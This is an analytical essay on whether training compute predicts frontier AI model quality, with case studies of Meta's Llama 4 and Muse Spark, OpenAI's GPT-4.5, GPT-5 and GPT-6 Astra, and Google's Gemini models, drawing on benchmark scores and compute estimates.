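The best-documented reason is that Meta had no reasoning model, while Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all announced one by then. Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now* reported that Zuckerberg promised news of a "Llama 4 Reasoning" model within a month, but Epoch AI's table lists no new Meta model for another year.

DeepSeek's experience suggests how much this lowered Meta's score. DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model, R1, and gained 6.7 ECI points with about 6% more training compute. A similar gain would have raised Maverick's score to just under 140. Meta would still have been last of the five in July 2025, but only about three points behind Anthropic instead of ten.

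Meta also never released Behemoth, the only Llama 4 model trained with more compute than its predecessor, so nobody outside the company can say how good it was. Meta reported that Behemoth, while still in training, beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. If Behemoth had only matched GPT-4.5's ECI score of 137.6, Meta would have remained in last place. If scores had risen with compute as they did among the Llama 3.1 models, Behemoth would have scored about 145, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That estimate is probably too high, because Maverick had already gained some of Behemoth's ability through distillation.

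Meta acknowledged some of the technical difficulties. Llama 4 was its first mixture-of-experts family, and the company also changed how it handled images, chose training settings and did post-training. For Behemoth, it had to discard 95% of its examples of good answers to keep only the most useful ones, and rebuild its reinforcement learning software. These changes could explain delays or uneven quality, but Meta didn't blame them for the poor reception.

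Other explanations are hearsay. The Letter Two's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick* (2025) repeats a report that Meta postponed the launch several times because the models missed internal targets. The timing fits that report only loosely, since Zuckerberg had told investors in October 2024 to expect the smaller models early in 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a model whose weights it wouldn't publish. Neither report shows whether the problem was the data, the design or the people in charge.

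### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta reorganised its AI work in 2025 as Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited many researchers from rivals. It also spent about $15 billion on a deal to bring in Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, who now leads the laboratory's core team for language models. At the prices Epoch AI assumes for Meta's cloud contracts, that money would have rented about 1.3 million H100e for a year, more than the laboratory's whole fleet at the end of 2025. The deal also included a stake in Scale AI, so the money wasn't spent purely on talent, but it still suggests that Meta thought it lacked more than chips.

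Meta also bought more compute. The laboratory's fleet roughly quadrupled during 2025, and Meta signed cloud deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius worth roughly $7–8 billion a year. Little of that capacity was running by the end of 2025, and CoreWeave was probably supplying no more than a third of its share of that capacity in early 2026. Meta's planned one-gigawatt cluster, Prometheus, was still under construction in September 2025, and a larger one, Hyperion, is due to start operating in 2028.

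The first major result was Muse Spark, which Meta released on April 8, 2026. It scored 154.6 on ECI in the August table, with a 90% interval of 151.1 to 162.4. (It scored 152.6 in the September table, which was used for the earlier rankings.) Muse Spark was 3.3 points behind the best model when it came out, compared with 11.9 points for Maverick. It was within about a point of the best models from Google and Anthropic.

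Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, but it offered Muse Spark only as a service, with a plan to "eventually" release open versions. Epoch AI's table has no estimate of Muse Spark's training compute, so Meta, whose training runs were once the easiest to check, now reveals as little as its rivals.

### What the recovery says about compute

Compute, staff and methods all changed between Maverick and Muse Spark, and Meta's own record can't separate them. DeepSeek provides a rough comparison, because it started from the same score without Meta's money:

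| | Starting model | Later model | ECI gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 133.0 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 149.7 (April 2026) | 16.7 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 133.0 (April 2025) | Muse Spark, 154.6 (April 2026) | 21.5 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, only three times as much as V3, so most of its improvement must have come from better methods and data, including reasoning. Some may have come from other companies' models, since Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of training on Claude's answers.

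Meta could in principle have made most of its improvement in the same way. If Muse Spark was as efficient as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and scores rose with compute as they did for Llama 3.1, it needed only about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. The actual run may well have been much larger, but the jump in Meta's score isn't evidence of a giant training run.

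A larger fleet may also have helped because the new researchers needed chips for their experiments, and the promise of plenty of compute may have persuaded some of them to join. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, which came out the day before Muse Spark, argues that developers with the most compute also tend to attract the best researchers, because they can pay the most. It concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that better efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Meta's return is consistent with this, since it never had a tenfold disadvantage. But Meta also had enough compute to compete when it released Llama 4, so having enough didn't guarantee a good model.

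By June 2026 Meta was no longer an exception on ECI, where its model rank matched its fleet rank. In September it briefly rose to second among developers on the Artificial Analysis index with a model in limited preview, but by November it was well behind the leaders on the revised index.

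## OpenAI: GPT-4.5 against GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took about a sixth as much compute to train, but it scored 12 points higher on ECI. Comparing two models from one company removes many of the differences in staff, data and software that complicate a comparison between companies such as xAI and Anthropic. However, OpenAI's methods changed a great deal in those months.

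### What OpenAI said about GPT-4.5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes the model as the company's largest and as an example of what more pretraining can achieve without reasoning. "With every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities," OpenAI wrote. In a recorded conversation that Lockwood excerpts, OpenAI staff explained that each whole GPT number stands for about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and that they had aimed for a tenfold increase this time. That is half a step on a logarithmic scale, which is why the model is called GPT‑4.5.

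No single cluster was big enough for the run, so OpenAI had to change its training software to spread the work over several. Early on, faults slowed training so much that the estimated time to completion was around two years, until engineers fixed the worst ones. Epoch AI thinks the run probably lasted from May to September 2024.

OpenAI's staff also said that the supply of some kinds of data had started to limit them, as well as compute. The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for parameters and data. A developer that runs short of new text can still make its model larger, but the data term stops shrinking, so each further tenfold increase in compute achieves less.

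In the safety report published with GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the model "is not a frontier model" and that it did worse than the company's reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, on most tests of dangerous capabilities. Interconnects' *GPT 4.5* points out that the updated report omits the first statement. METR quickly tested an earlier version of the model and estimated its time horizon at around 30 minutes. The model's overall results were between those of GPT-4o and o1.

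GPT-4.5 was also expensive. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which were 30 and 15 times the GPT-4o prices of $2.50 and $10. OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep the model in its API, the service that lets other companies build products on its models.

### Were the gains modest?

Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its largest and most knowledgeable model yet* called the model "a modest upgrade from GPT-4o". OpenAI's own results, in percent, suggest that the size of the upgrade depends on the subject. The last column gives the share of GPT-4o's failures that GPT-4.5 eliminated. On GPQA, for example, the failure rate fell by 38%, from 46.4% to 28.6%.

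| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Reduction in failures from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA (facts about people) | 78 | 28 | 55 | – | 69% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5 | 38.2 | 47 | 15 | 39% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4 | 53.6 | – | 79.7 | 38% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 9.3 | – | 87.3 | 30% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 85.1 | 81.5 | – | 81.1 | 19% |
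| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 32.6 | 23.3 | – | 10.8 | 12% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 38.0 | 30.7 | – | 61.0 | 11% |

GPT-4.5 knew far more facts than GPT-4o and was much better at science questions, so "modest" doesn't describe those gains. It does describe the gains in programming, where many paying customers were choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an even older Claude model, which would have been "a big disaster" for the company.

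The comparison with o1 is probably the most informative, because OpenAI made both o1 and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumes that o1 started from GPT-4o, which took 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and that the reasoning training added between 1% and 30%. At the high end, o1 took about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixth of Epoch AI's main figure for GPT-4.5. But o1 scores about five points higher than GPT-4.5 on ECI. Since o1 was already in first place, the release of GPT-4.5 did not improve OpenAI's rank on that index.

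Arena's voters liked GPT-4.5 much more. Sharma's *GPT 4.5 Becomes #1 on Chatbot Arena!* (2025) reported that it had reached first place by March 3 with about 3,200 votes. A rating based on that many votes against evenly matched opponents has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so it isn't surprising that xAI's Grok 3 shared first place overall. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reported that GPT-4.5 also led with style control. Its popularity therefore didn't come just from long or heavily formatted answers.

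The lead lasted about three weeks. By March 26, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 40 points ahead of both models (Sharma, 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump*). A 40-point lead means winning about 56% of votes. Around the same time, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which gained 30 points and also passed GPT-4.5 (Geekflare, *Is ChatGPT-4o Now the Best AI Model?*). GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model, and GPT-4o was much cheaper.

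In April OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on July 14. It recommended using GPT-4.1 instead, a cheaper model that OpenAI said performed better on several benchmarks. Some developers objected. One wrote in the forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* that GPT-4.5 was so much better that they would pay more for it. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that ChatGPT subscribers could still choose GPT-4.5.

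### On trend, but not in the lead

Many people took GPT-4.5's disappointing reception as evidence that pretraining had stopped working. Lockwood called the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". tmychow's essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tests this idea by considering how good the model should have been, given its compute.

The essay uses eight text-only Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so its methods probably didn't improve much between the first and the last, and most of the difference in performance should come from compute. The test has three steps:

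1. Fit a relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores for the eight models.
2. Estimate GPT-4.5's compute. The essay puts GPT-4 at about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, based on reports of its size, its chips and its predecessor's compute, and assumes ten times as much for GPT-4.5.
3. Extend the fitted relationship to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP and compare the prediction with GPT-4.5's actual scores.

GPT-4.5 came out on the trend or above it. ECI gives a similar result. Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.0 with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the scores of the Llama 3.1 models rose by about nine points per tenfold increase in compute. The prediction for a model trained with C FLOP is therefore

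129.0 + 9 × log₁₀(C / (3.8 × 10^25))

For GPT-4.5, with Epoch AI's main figure of 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, this gives a predicted score of 138.0. The actual score was 137.6. Estimates based on the number of chips and days of training range from about 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which gives predictions from 133.5 to 139.5.

Neither test is very strict. The largest Llama model had about a seventh of the compute that the essay assumes for GPT-4.5, so the prediction is a long extrapolation. A reader also points out in a comment under the essay that post-training has become more effective and perhaps more focused on popular benchmarks. Without access to the models as they were before post-training, outsiders can't tell how much of the score comes from pretraining. Still, GPT-4.5 didn't fall well short of the prediction, as it should have if pretraining had stopped helping at this scale.

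GPT-4.5 scored roughly what this trend predicts for its compute, but it ranked below rivals with better training methods. The main difference in February 2025 was reasoning, which took less compute than a larger training run would need for the same gain. Reasoning was worth six to seven ECI points for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek's V3. A similar gain would have taken GPT-4.5 to about 144 points, ahead of o1 (142.7) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8). It would have been the best model on ECI for about a month, until Gemini 2.5 Pro came out.

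The model's age may have made this worse. OpenAI probably finished the main training run about five months before the release, and The Decoder noted that the model's knowledge ended in October 2023. The Decoder also suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better partly because developers had since learned to make better artificial training data.

Expectations were also high. GPT-4 had been much better than GPT-3.5, but by early 2025 users were comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and the reasoning models rather than the original GPT-4. Researchers had already made much of the improvement available from better tuning and data. According to tmychow, the best models of mid-2024 matched or beat GPT-4 at a quarter to an eighth of its size.

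### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

The same Llama trend predicts too low a score for GPT-5. At Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, it predicts about 131, but GPT-5 scored 150. A model trained with Meta's 2024 methods would have needed more than 100 times as much compute to score as high.

Epoch AI attributes much of this to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new methods for training reasoning models then made it useful to spend much more on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that they allowed a developer to cut pretraining compute by roughly a factor of ten and get the same performance. It illustrates this with round numbers for a model like GPT-4.5:

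| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The total falls by a factor of 9.2. The same numbers also show why OpenAI would spend additional money on post-training. Tripling the $200 million of pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the $2 million of post-training would cost another $4 million. Epoch AI thinks that tripling post-training was at least as useful, so OpenAI could get the same improvement for about a hundredth of the price.

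The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks. If it is right, reasoning added about nine ECI points, roughly half of GPT-5's 19-point lead over the Llama trend. Ordinary progress could explain most of the other half, since Epoch AI's best guess is that general progress also raises efficiency tenfold a year, and GPT-5 came out about a year after Llama 3.1. But the two gains may overlap, because reasoning is itself part of recent progress.

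Epoch AI gives several reasons why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, which already existed. Each attempt at a task in reinforcement learning takes longer and costs more with a larger model. Researchers also need to create enough good tasks and run many experiments to find out what works. OpenAI was short of time because customers had been waiting for something called GPT-5 since late 2023 and Anthropic was ahead in coding. The cost of serving a large model may have mattered too, but Epoch AI is less sure about this because OpenAI could have trained a smaller model to imitate the large one.

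xAI's experience gives some support to the idea that the methods weren't ready for the largest models. Grok 4 combined a very large model with a great deal of reinforcement learning, but it still scored below GPT-5.

A much larger pretraining run wasn't a realistic alternative either. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have taken at least 10^27 FLOP. You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed to use about half of them for three months for such a run, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI needed those chips to run experiments and serve its users.

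This comparison depends on outside estimates, since OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model. If GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the lowest of the rival estimates, the two runs were about the same size. But Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-4.5's run was larger, and OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 is consistent with this. The report lists the older model that each version of GPT-5 succeeds, and the list includes GPT-4o and o3 but not GPT-4.5.

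### A smaller run with more research behind it

OpenAI's final training run shrank between the two models, but its research budget grew:

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10^26 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| OpenAI's spending on research compute | About $5 billion (2024) | About $9 billion (2025, projected) |
| ECI score | 137.6 | 150.0 |

GPT-5 was a much better model than GPT-4.5. It came with 83% less compute if compute is measured by the final training run, but 80% more if it is measured by research spending. OpenAI's total fleet grew even faster, by a factor of about 4.5 during 2025.

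The match between OpenAI's budget and its scores is the less informative result, because both rise nearly every year and would match even if one had no effect on the other. It is more surprising that a much smaller run produced a much better model, and this is strong evidence against using run size to predict rank. But it doesn't show that OpenAI could have made GPT-5 with a smaller fleet. The experiments behind the new post-training methods took a lot of compute, as Sutskever's 2017 argument would suggest, and the figure for the final run doesn't include it.

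The two measures are also not always clearly separate. Epoch AI suggests that a developer might use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. If OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, counting all of GPT-4.5's compute towards GPT-5 would bring GPT-5's total to about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than GPT-4.5's. There is no public evidence on whether OpenAI did this.

Epoch AI also found a wider pattern in which the largest models were often not the best. The compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, but most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

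### The forecast about GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that post-training was cheap to expand only while it was small. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the example would become $200 million after eight months. Tripling it would then cost as much as tripling the original pretraining budget, and OpenAI would have to increase its total compute to keep improving its models. Epoch AI added that its prediction could be wrong if there was a shortage of good data or training tasks.

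The essay by tmychow made a similar prediction for a different reason. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, and the developer pays for every token. At some point, a larger model that needs fewer steps becomes cheaper to serve.

OpenAI's next large pretraining effort after GPT-4.5 seems to have been GPT-5.5, in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* reports that OpenAI had not pretrained a model from scratch since GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5 and the versions up to GPT-5.4 didn't start from a completely new pretrained model, which would help explain why GPT-5's training run was so small. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 needed fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 for the same tasks, as tmychow's argument would predict if GPT-5.5 was larger.

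GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described it as the company's largest training run so far and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. If that is accurate, Epoch AI's forecast was correct. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute in FLOP, and Artificial Analysis notes that the company hasn't disclosed the model's size.

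The number of chips makes the claim easy to believe. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that they were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If these were GB200s, each was about 2.53 times as fast as an H100, so at 40% utilisation 100,000 of them would perform

100,000 × 2.53 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP per day

They would pass Epoch AI's main estimate for GPT-4.5 after 44 days and the top of the cluster range after 65. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could do that many runs in a month. Together, those runs would also use slightly more compute than GPT-4.5 did.

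A forecast by You is harder to check. He told Transformer in 2025 that he didn't expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. OpenAI's chips in Texas could have completed one in about 116 days, but OpenAI hasn't said how long pretraining took. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in March 2026 that the company was using the Texas site to train what he thought would be the best model in the world. The web page *GPT 6* quotes him and takes this to mean GPT-6, but he may have meant GPT-5.5, which came out the next month.

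How much OpenAI gained from the larger run depends on the test. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark as saying that the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra was larger than the previous one, judging by tests during pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of long tasks in a computer terminal, rose from 37.3% to 57.9%. But on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, Astra scored 61.2 points, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

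Astra ranked first on ECI, two points ahead of Fable 5.1. This would be evidence that larger training runs produce better models if Fable 5.1's run was smaller than Astra's, but Anthropic hasn't published its size.

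## Google: from behind GPT-4 to the top of the rankings

Google already had more AI computing power than any other company in 2023, according to SemiAnalysis, and still did at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But its best models trailed GPT-4 until 2024, and it did not lead ECI until March 2025. It then lost the lead, regained it for three weeks, and dropped to third in 2026. That autumn, its Gemini 4 models reached first place on two leaderboards.

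### The 2023 forecast

Patel and Nishball made the best-known forecast about Google's compute in an essay on August 28, 2023. They predicted that Google would reach five times GPT-4's total pretraining compute before the end of the year, and saw a clear path to 20 times by the end of 2024. A repost of the essay gives 100 times instead of 20, so they probably changed the figure after publication.

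Both predictions were about compute, and the essay left open whether Google had "the stomach" to release such models. But many readers took the essay as a forecast of model quality. Business Insider's *AI bros are at war* (2023) summarised the argument as Google winning because it had the most top chips. BeInCrypto reported that Sam Altman joked that Google had got SemiAnalysis to publish its "internal marketing/recruiting chart". DailyAI's *Google's Gemini is expected to outperform GPT-4* (2023) explained that "5X" meant compute, but still expected Gemini to beat GPT-4 "by some distance".

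The model in question was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. Google hasn't said how much compute it took. Industry reports put the number of chips at 57,000 to 77,000 TPUv4s, which are Google's own design. A TPUv4 can perform 2.75 × 10^14 operations per second, so a run of 100 days at 40% utilisation would give

57,000 × (100 × 86,400) × (2.75 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP

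at the low end and 7.3 × 10^25 at the high end. That is 2.6 to 3.5 times the estimate for GPT-4. To reach five times, Google would have needed to run the chips for about five to six months, which is possible but longer than usual.

| Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times GPT-4's pretraining compute | End of 2023 | Probably missed, but by less than a factor of two |
| A clear path to 20 times | End of 2024 | Google had enough chips, but may not have done such a run |
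| A clear path to 100 times (repost) | End of 2024 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Gemini beats GPT-4 (readers' version) | December 2023 | About five months late on ECI |

The verdicts for 2024 depend on the size of DeepMind's fleet, which Epoch AI puts at about 420,000 H100 equivalents at the end of that year. A training run with 20 times GPT-4's compute would have taken 100,000 H100s about four months. A run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have taken the entire year-end fleet nearly five months, and the fleet was smaller earlier in the year.

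### From Bard to first place

Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023 and soon ran it on a model called PaLM 2. The table compares each of Google's best models with the best model from any other developer at the time of its release, using scores from Epoch AI's ECI table of September 2026. Some developers have no scores for the early dates.

| Date | Google's best model | ECI | Compared with best rival | Google's rank |
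|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PaLM 2-L | 114.7 | −11.5 | 2 of 3 |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 116.9 | −9.3 | 3 of 4 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 127.2 | −1.6 | 2 of 4 |
| September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (updated) | 132.7 | −4.0 | 2 of 4 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | +2.0 | 1 of 5 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | +2.8 | 1 of 5 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | −1.6 | 3 of 5 |

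Gemini 1.0 Ultra isn't in the table because it has no ECI score. Google reported that Ultra beat GPT-4 on MMLU by 90.0% to 86.4%, but Ultra's score used 32 sampled answers per question. When both models answered once after seeing five examples, GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7%. Ultra wasn't available to the public until February 2024. At best, Google had matched a model that OpenAI finished training in August 2022.

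Gemini 1.5 Pro passed the original GPT-4 on ECI in May 2024, one day after OpenAI moved further ahead with GPT-4o. By late July Google had fallen to fourth, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The updated 1.5 Pro brought it back to second in September, but OpenAI's first reasoning models had just widened the gap between Google and first place. Google fell to third in October when Anthropic passed it, and returned to second in December with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

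Gemini 2.5 Pro led ECI for 16 days, until OpenAI released o3, or for about three weeks counting from its first appearance on Arena. By the end of September Google was fourth, though only about a point behind second place. Gemini 3 Pro then led for 23 days, until GPT-5.2 Pro came out. According to SemiAnalysis, Gemini 3 Pro's release led Altman to declare a "code red" at OpenAI. Both times Google took the lead, its model's error bars overlapped with those of the model it overtook.

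### The slip in 2026

Google was still close to the top early in the year. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported a near tie on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, with 50 points for GPT-5.2, 49 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place on the index with 57 points, four more than Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Gemini 3.1 Pro came third on ECI, where the leader was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which isn't among the top five that The Decoder listed.

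Google then went more than seven months without releasing a new model above its smaller, cheaper Flash class. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its planned June launch, and SemiAnalysis wrote in August that Google had quietly cancelled it.

That gap in releases explains most of Google's slip. The best ECI score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a developer whose best score did not change from February 19 to June 30 should have fallen about five points further behind. Google fell 6.3 points further behind, from 1.6 to 7.9.

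On August 5, Google replaced DeepMind's leadership. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, gave up day-to-day management, and Jeff Dean, who had started Google's TPU programme, left to found a company. Two days later, SemiAnalysis wrote that Google's odds of having the best model again "have dropped to zero". In July, it had told clients that Meta and xAI would probably both pass Google by the end of the year. It blamed slow decisions, the loss of many reinforcement learning researchers, and poor allocation of chips.

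### Gemini 4

A Google model topped the Intelligence Index 82 days after that forecast. The scores below come from two versions of the index, so the first score can't be compared directly with the others.

| Date | Model | Index score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30 | Gemini 4 Argon | 53 (version 4) | Level with GPT-6 Astra |
| October 27 | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 (version 5) | Behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
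| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 (version 5) | First, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 (version 5) | Third |

Argon had tied with GPT-6 Astra, but it fell seven points behind when Artificial Analysis changed its tests. Carbon took first place the next day. It had the best score on four of the nine tests, mostly in knowledge, reasoning and science, and was weaker at office work. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) notes that only selected users had access to Carbon, so Google didn't lead among models that anyone could use.

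Carbon led for about 12 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model 65 points. Neon was publicly available from the start, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked it behind only Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google did better on Arena. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that Argon passed Claude Opus 5.5 around October 1 and that Carbon, Argon and Neon held the top three places for text on November 22. By then a Google model had led for more than seven weeks, longer than Google's two ECI leads combined. However, Carbon's 16-point lead over Meta's Muse Wonder means it would win only about 52% of votes between the two. On Arena's leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks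 with software tools), Fable 5.2 was first and Carbon fourth.

SemiAnalysis was therefore wrong about the top of the rankings, at least on these two leaderboards. It was also wrong about Meta and xAI as of November. But Google probably began training the Gemini 4 models before the August departures, so any harm from losing those researchers may appear only in later models.

### Why Google was late

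Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, and the combined teams built Gemini. A merger of that size could easily have delayed them by months, but it can't explain why Google was already behind, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 eight months before the merger. Competition between the two laboratories for chips and staff may have slowed Google more. The evidence for either explanation is little more than the order of events.

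Other evidence also suggests that Google's managers were slow to bet on language models. In 2020 Google built Meena, which Patel and Nishball say was briefly the best language model in the world. One of its researchers, Noam Shazeer, wrote an internal memo predicting that such models would eventually use most of the world's computing power, but decision makers mostly ignored it. SemiAnalysis adds that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but wasn't allowed to release it because of fears that it would harm Google's main business.

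OpenAI overtook Meena within months by training GPT-3 with about 12 times as much compute. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Patel and Nishball say that Meena took 14 times as much compute as GPT-2, which would be about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Their claim that GPT-3 took over 4,000 times as much as Meena therefore can't be right. Google could have done a run the size of GPT-3's, but OpenAI chose to do it first, even though it had far fewer chips.

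Competition for chips inside Google is a better explanation for 2026 than for 2023, for which there are no good figures. According to SemiAnalysis, the Gemini team and Google Cloud "used to desperately fight for compute allocation", and the cloud business won. It estimated that Google was selling more than 20% of its TPU shipments from mid-2026 to the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, on top of the chips Anthropic rents. Google had a financial reason to favor the cloud business. SemiAnalysis put Gemini's revenue at $12 billion a year and projected that outside customers would be paying nearly $200 billion a year for Google's AI chips and cloud services by the end of 2027.

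But DeepMind probably still had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, and six months later Anthropic's models were well ahead of DeepMind's. A shortage of chips may have slowed Google down, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic did better with fewer chips.

The remaining explanation is that Google needed time to turn its chips into better methods. Its rise to first place in March 2025 coincided with its move to reasoning models, which OpenAI had introduced six months earlier. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 135.6 in February 2025, and less than two months later Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nine points higher. At the rate seen in the Llama 3.1 models, a nine-point gain would take ten times as much compute. Reasoning alone added six to seven points for Alibaba and DeepSeek, so it probably accounts for most of Google's gain.

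Google's recovery in late 2026 followed a similar pattern. Its models had long been weak at agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 53 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Argon led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 23 points on the whole index. Google had already gained 11 of those points with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from its smaller class, so nearly half of the improvement didn't require a large model. The other 12 could have come from a larger training run, newer methods or both.

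### What TPUs explain

TPUs are the main reason Google has so much compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that they made up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Without them, Google would have owned less AI compute than Meta. Patel and Nishball considered Google's efficient infrastructure its most important advantage.

The timing doesn't suggest that TPUs alone produced Google's rise. Google was already training on them when it trailed GPT-4, and it had more of them than ever when it slipped in 2026. The design of the early chips doesn't clearly explain why Google trailed, either. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2023 that Google couldn't have designed the TPUv4 with large language models in mind, but it said the same of Nvidia's A100, which OpenAI used for GPT-4. Anthropic also rents TPUs, so any training advantage they give isn't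 exclusive to Google.

TPUs may help more after training, by making it cheaper to run a model for longer on each task. Argon used 62,000 output tokens per task to match GPT-6 Astra's score on the Intelligence Index, compared with Astra's 27,000, but cost only about 1.2 times as much per task at Google's standard prices. On a separate index of coding agents, Neon scored 59 at $6.86 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $12.61. These figures are only indirect evidence that TPUs are cheap, because they show what customers pay, and Google may be accepting lower profits to attract customers.

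### Alphabet's chips or DeepMind's

How surprising Google's record is depends on whether one counts all the chips its parent company, Alphabet, owns or only those DeepMind uses. At the end of 2025, Alphabet owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but DeepMind probably used slightly less than OpenAI.

| Date | Google's ECI rank | Rank by chips owned | Rank by chips used |
|---|---|---|---|
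| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| July 2025 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| June 2026 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| August 13, 2026 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

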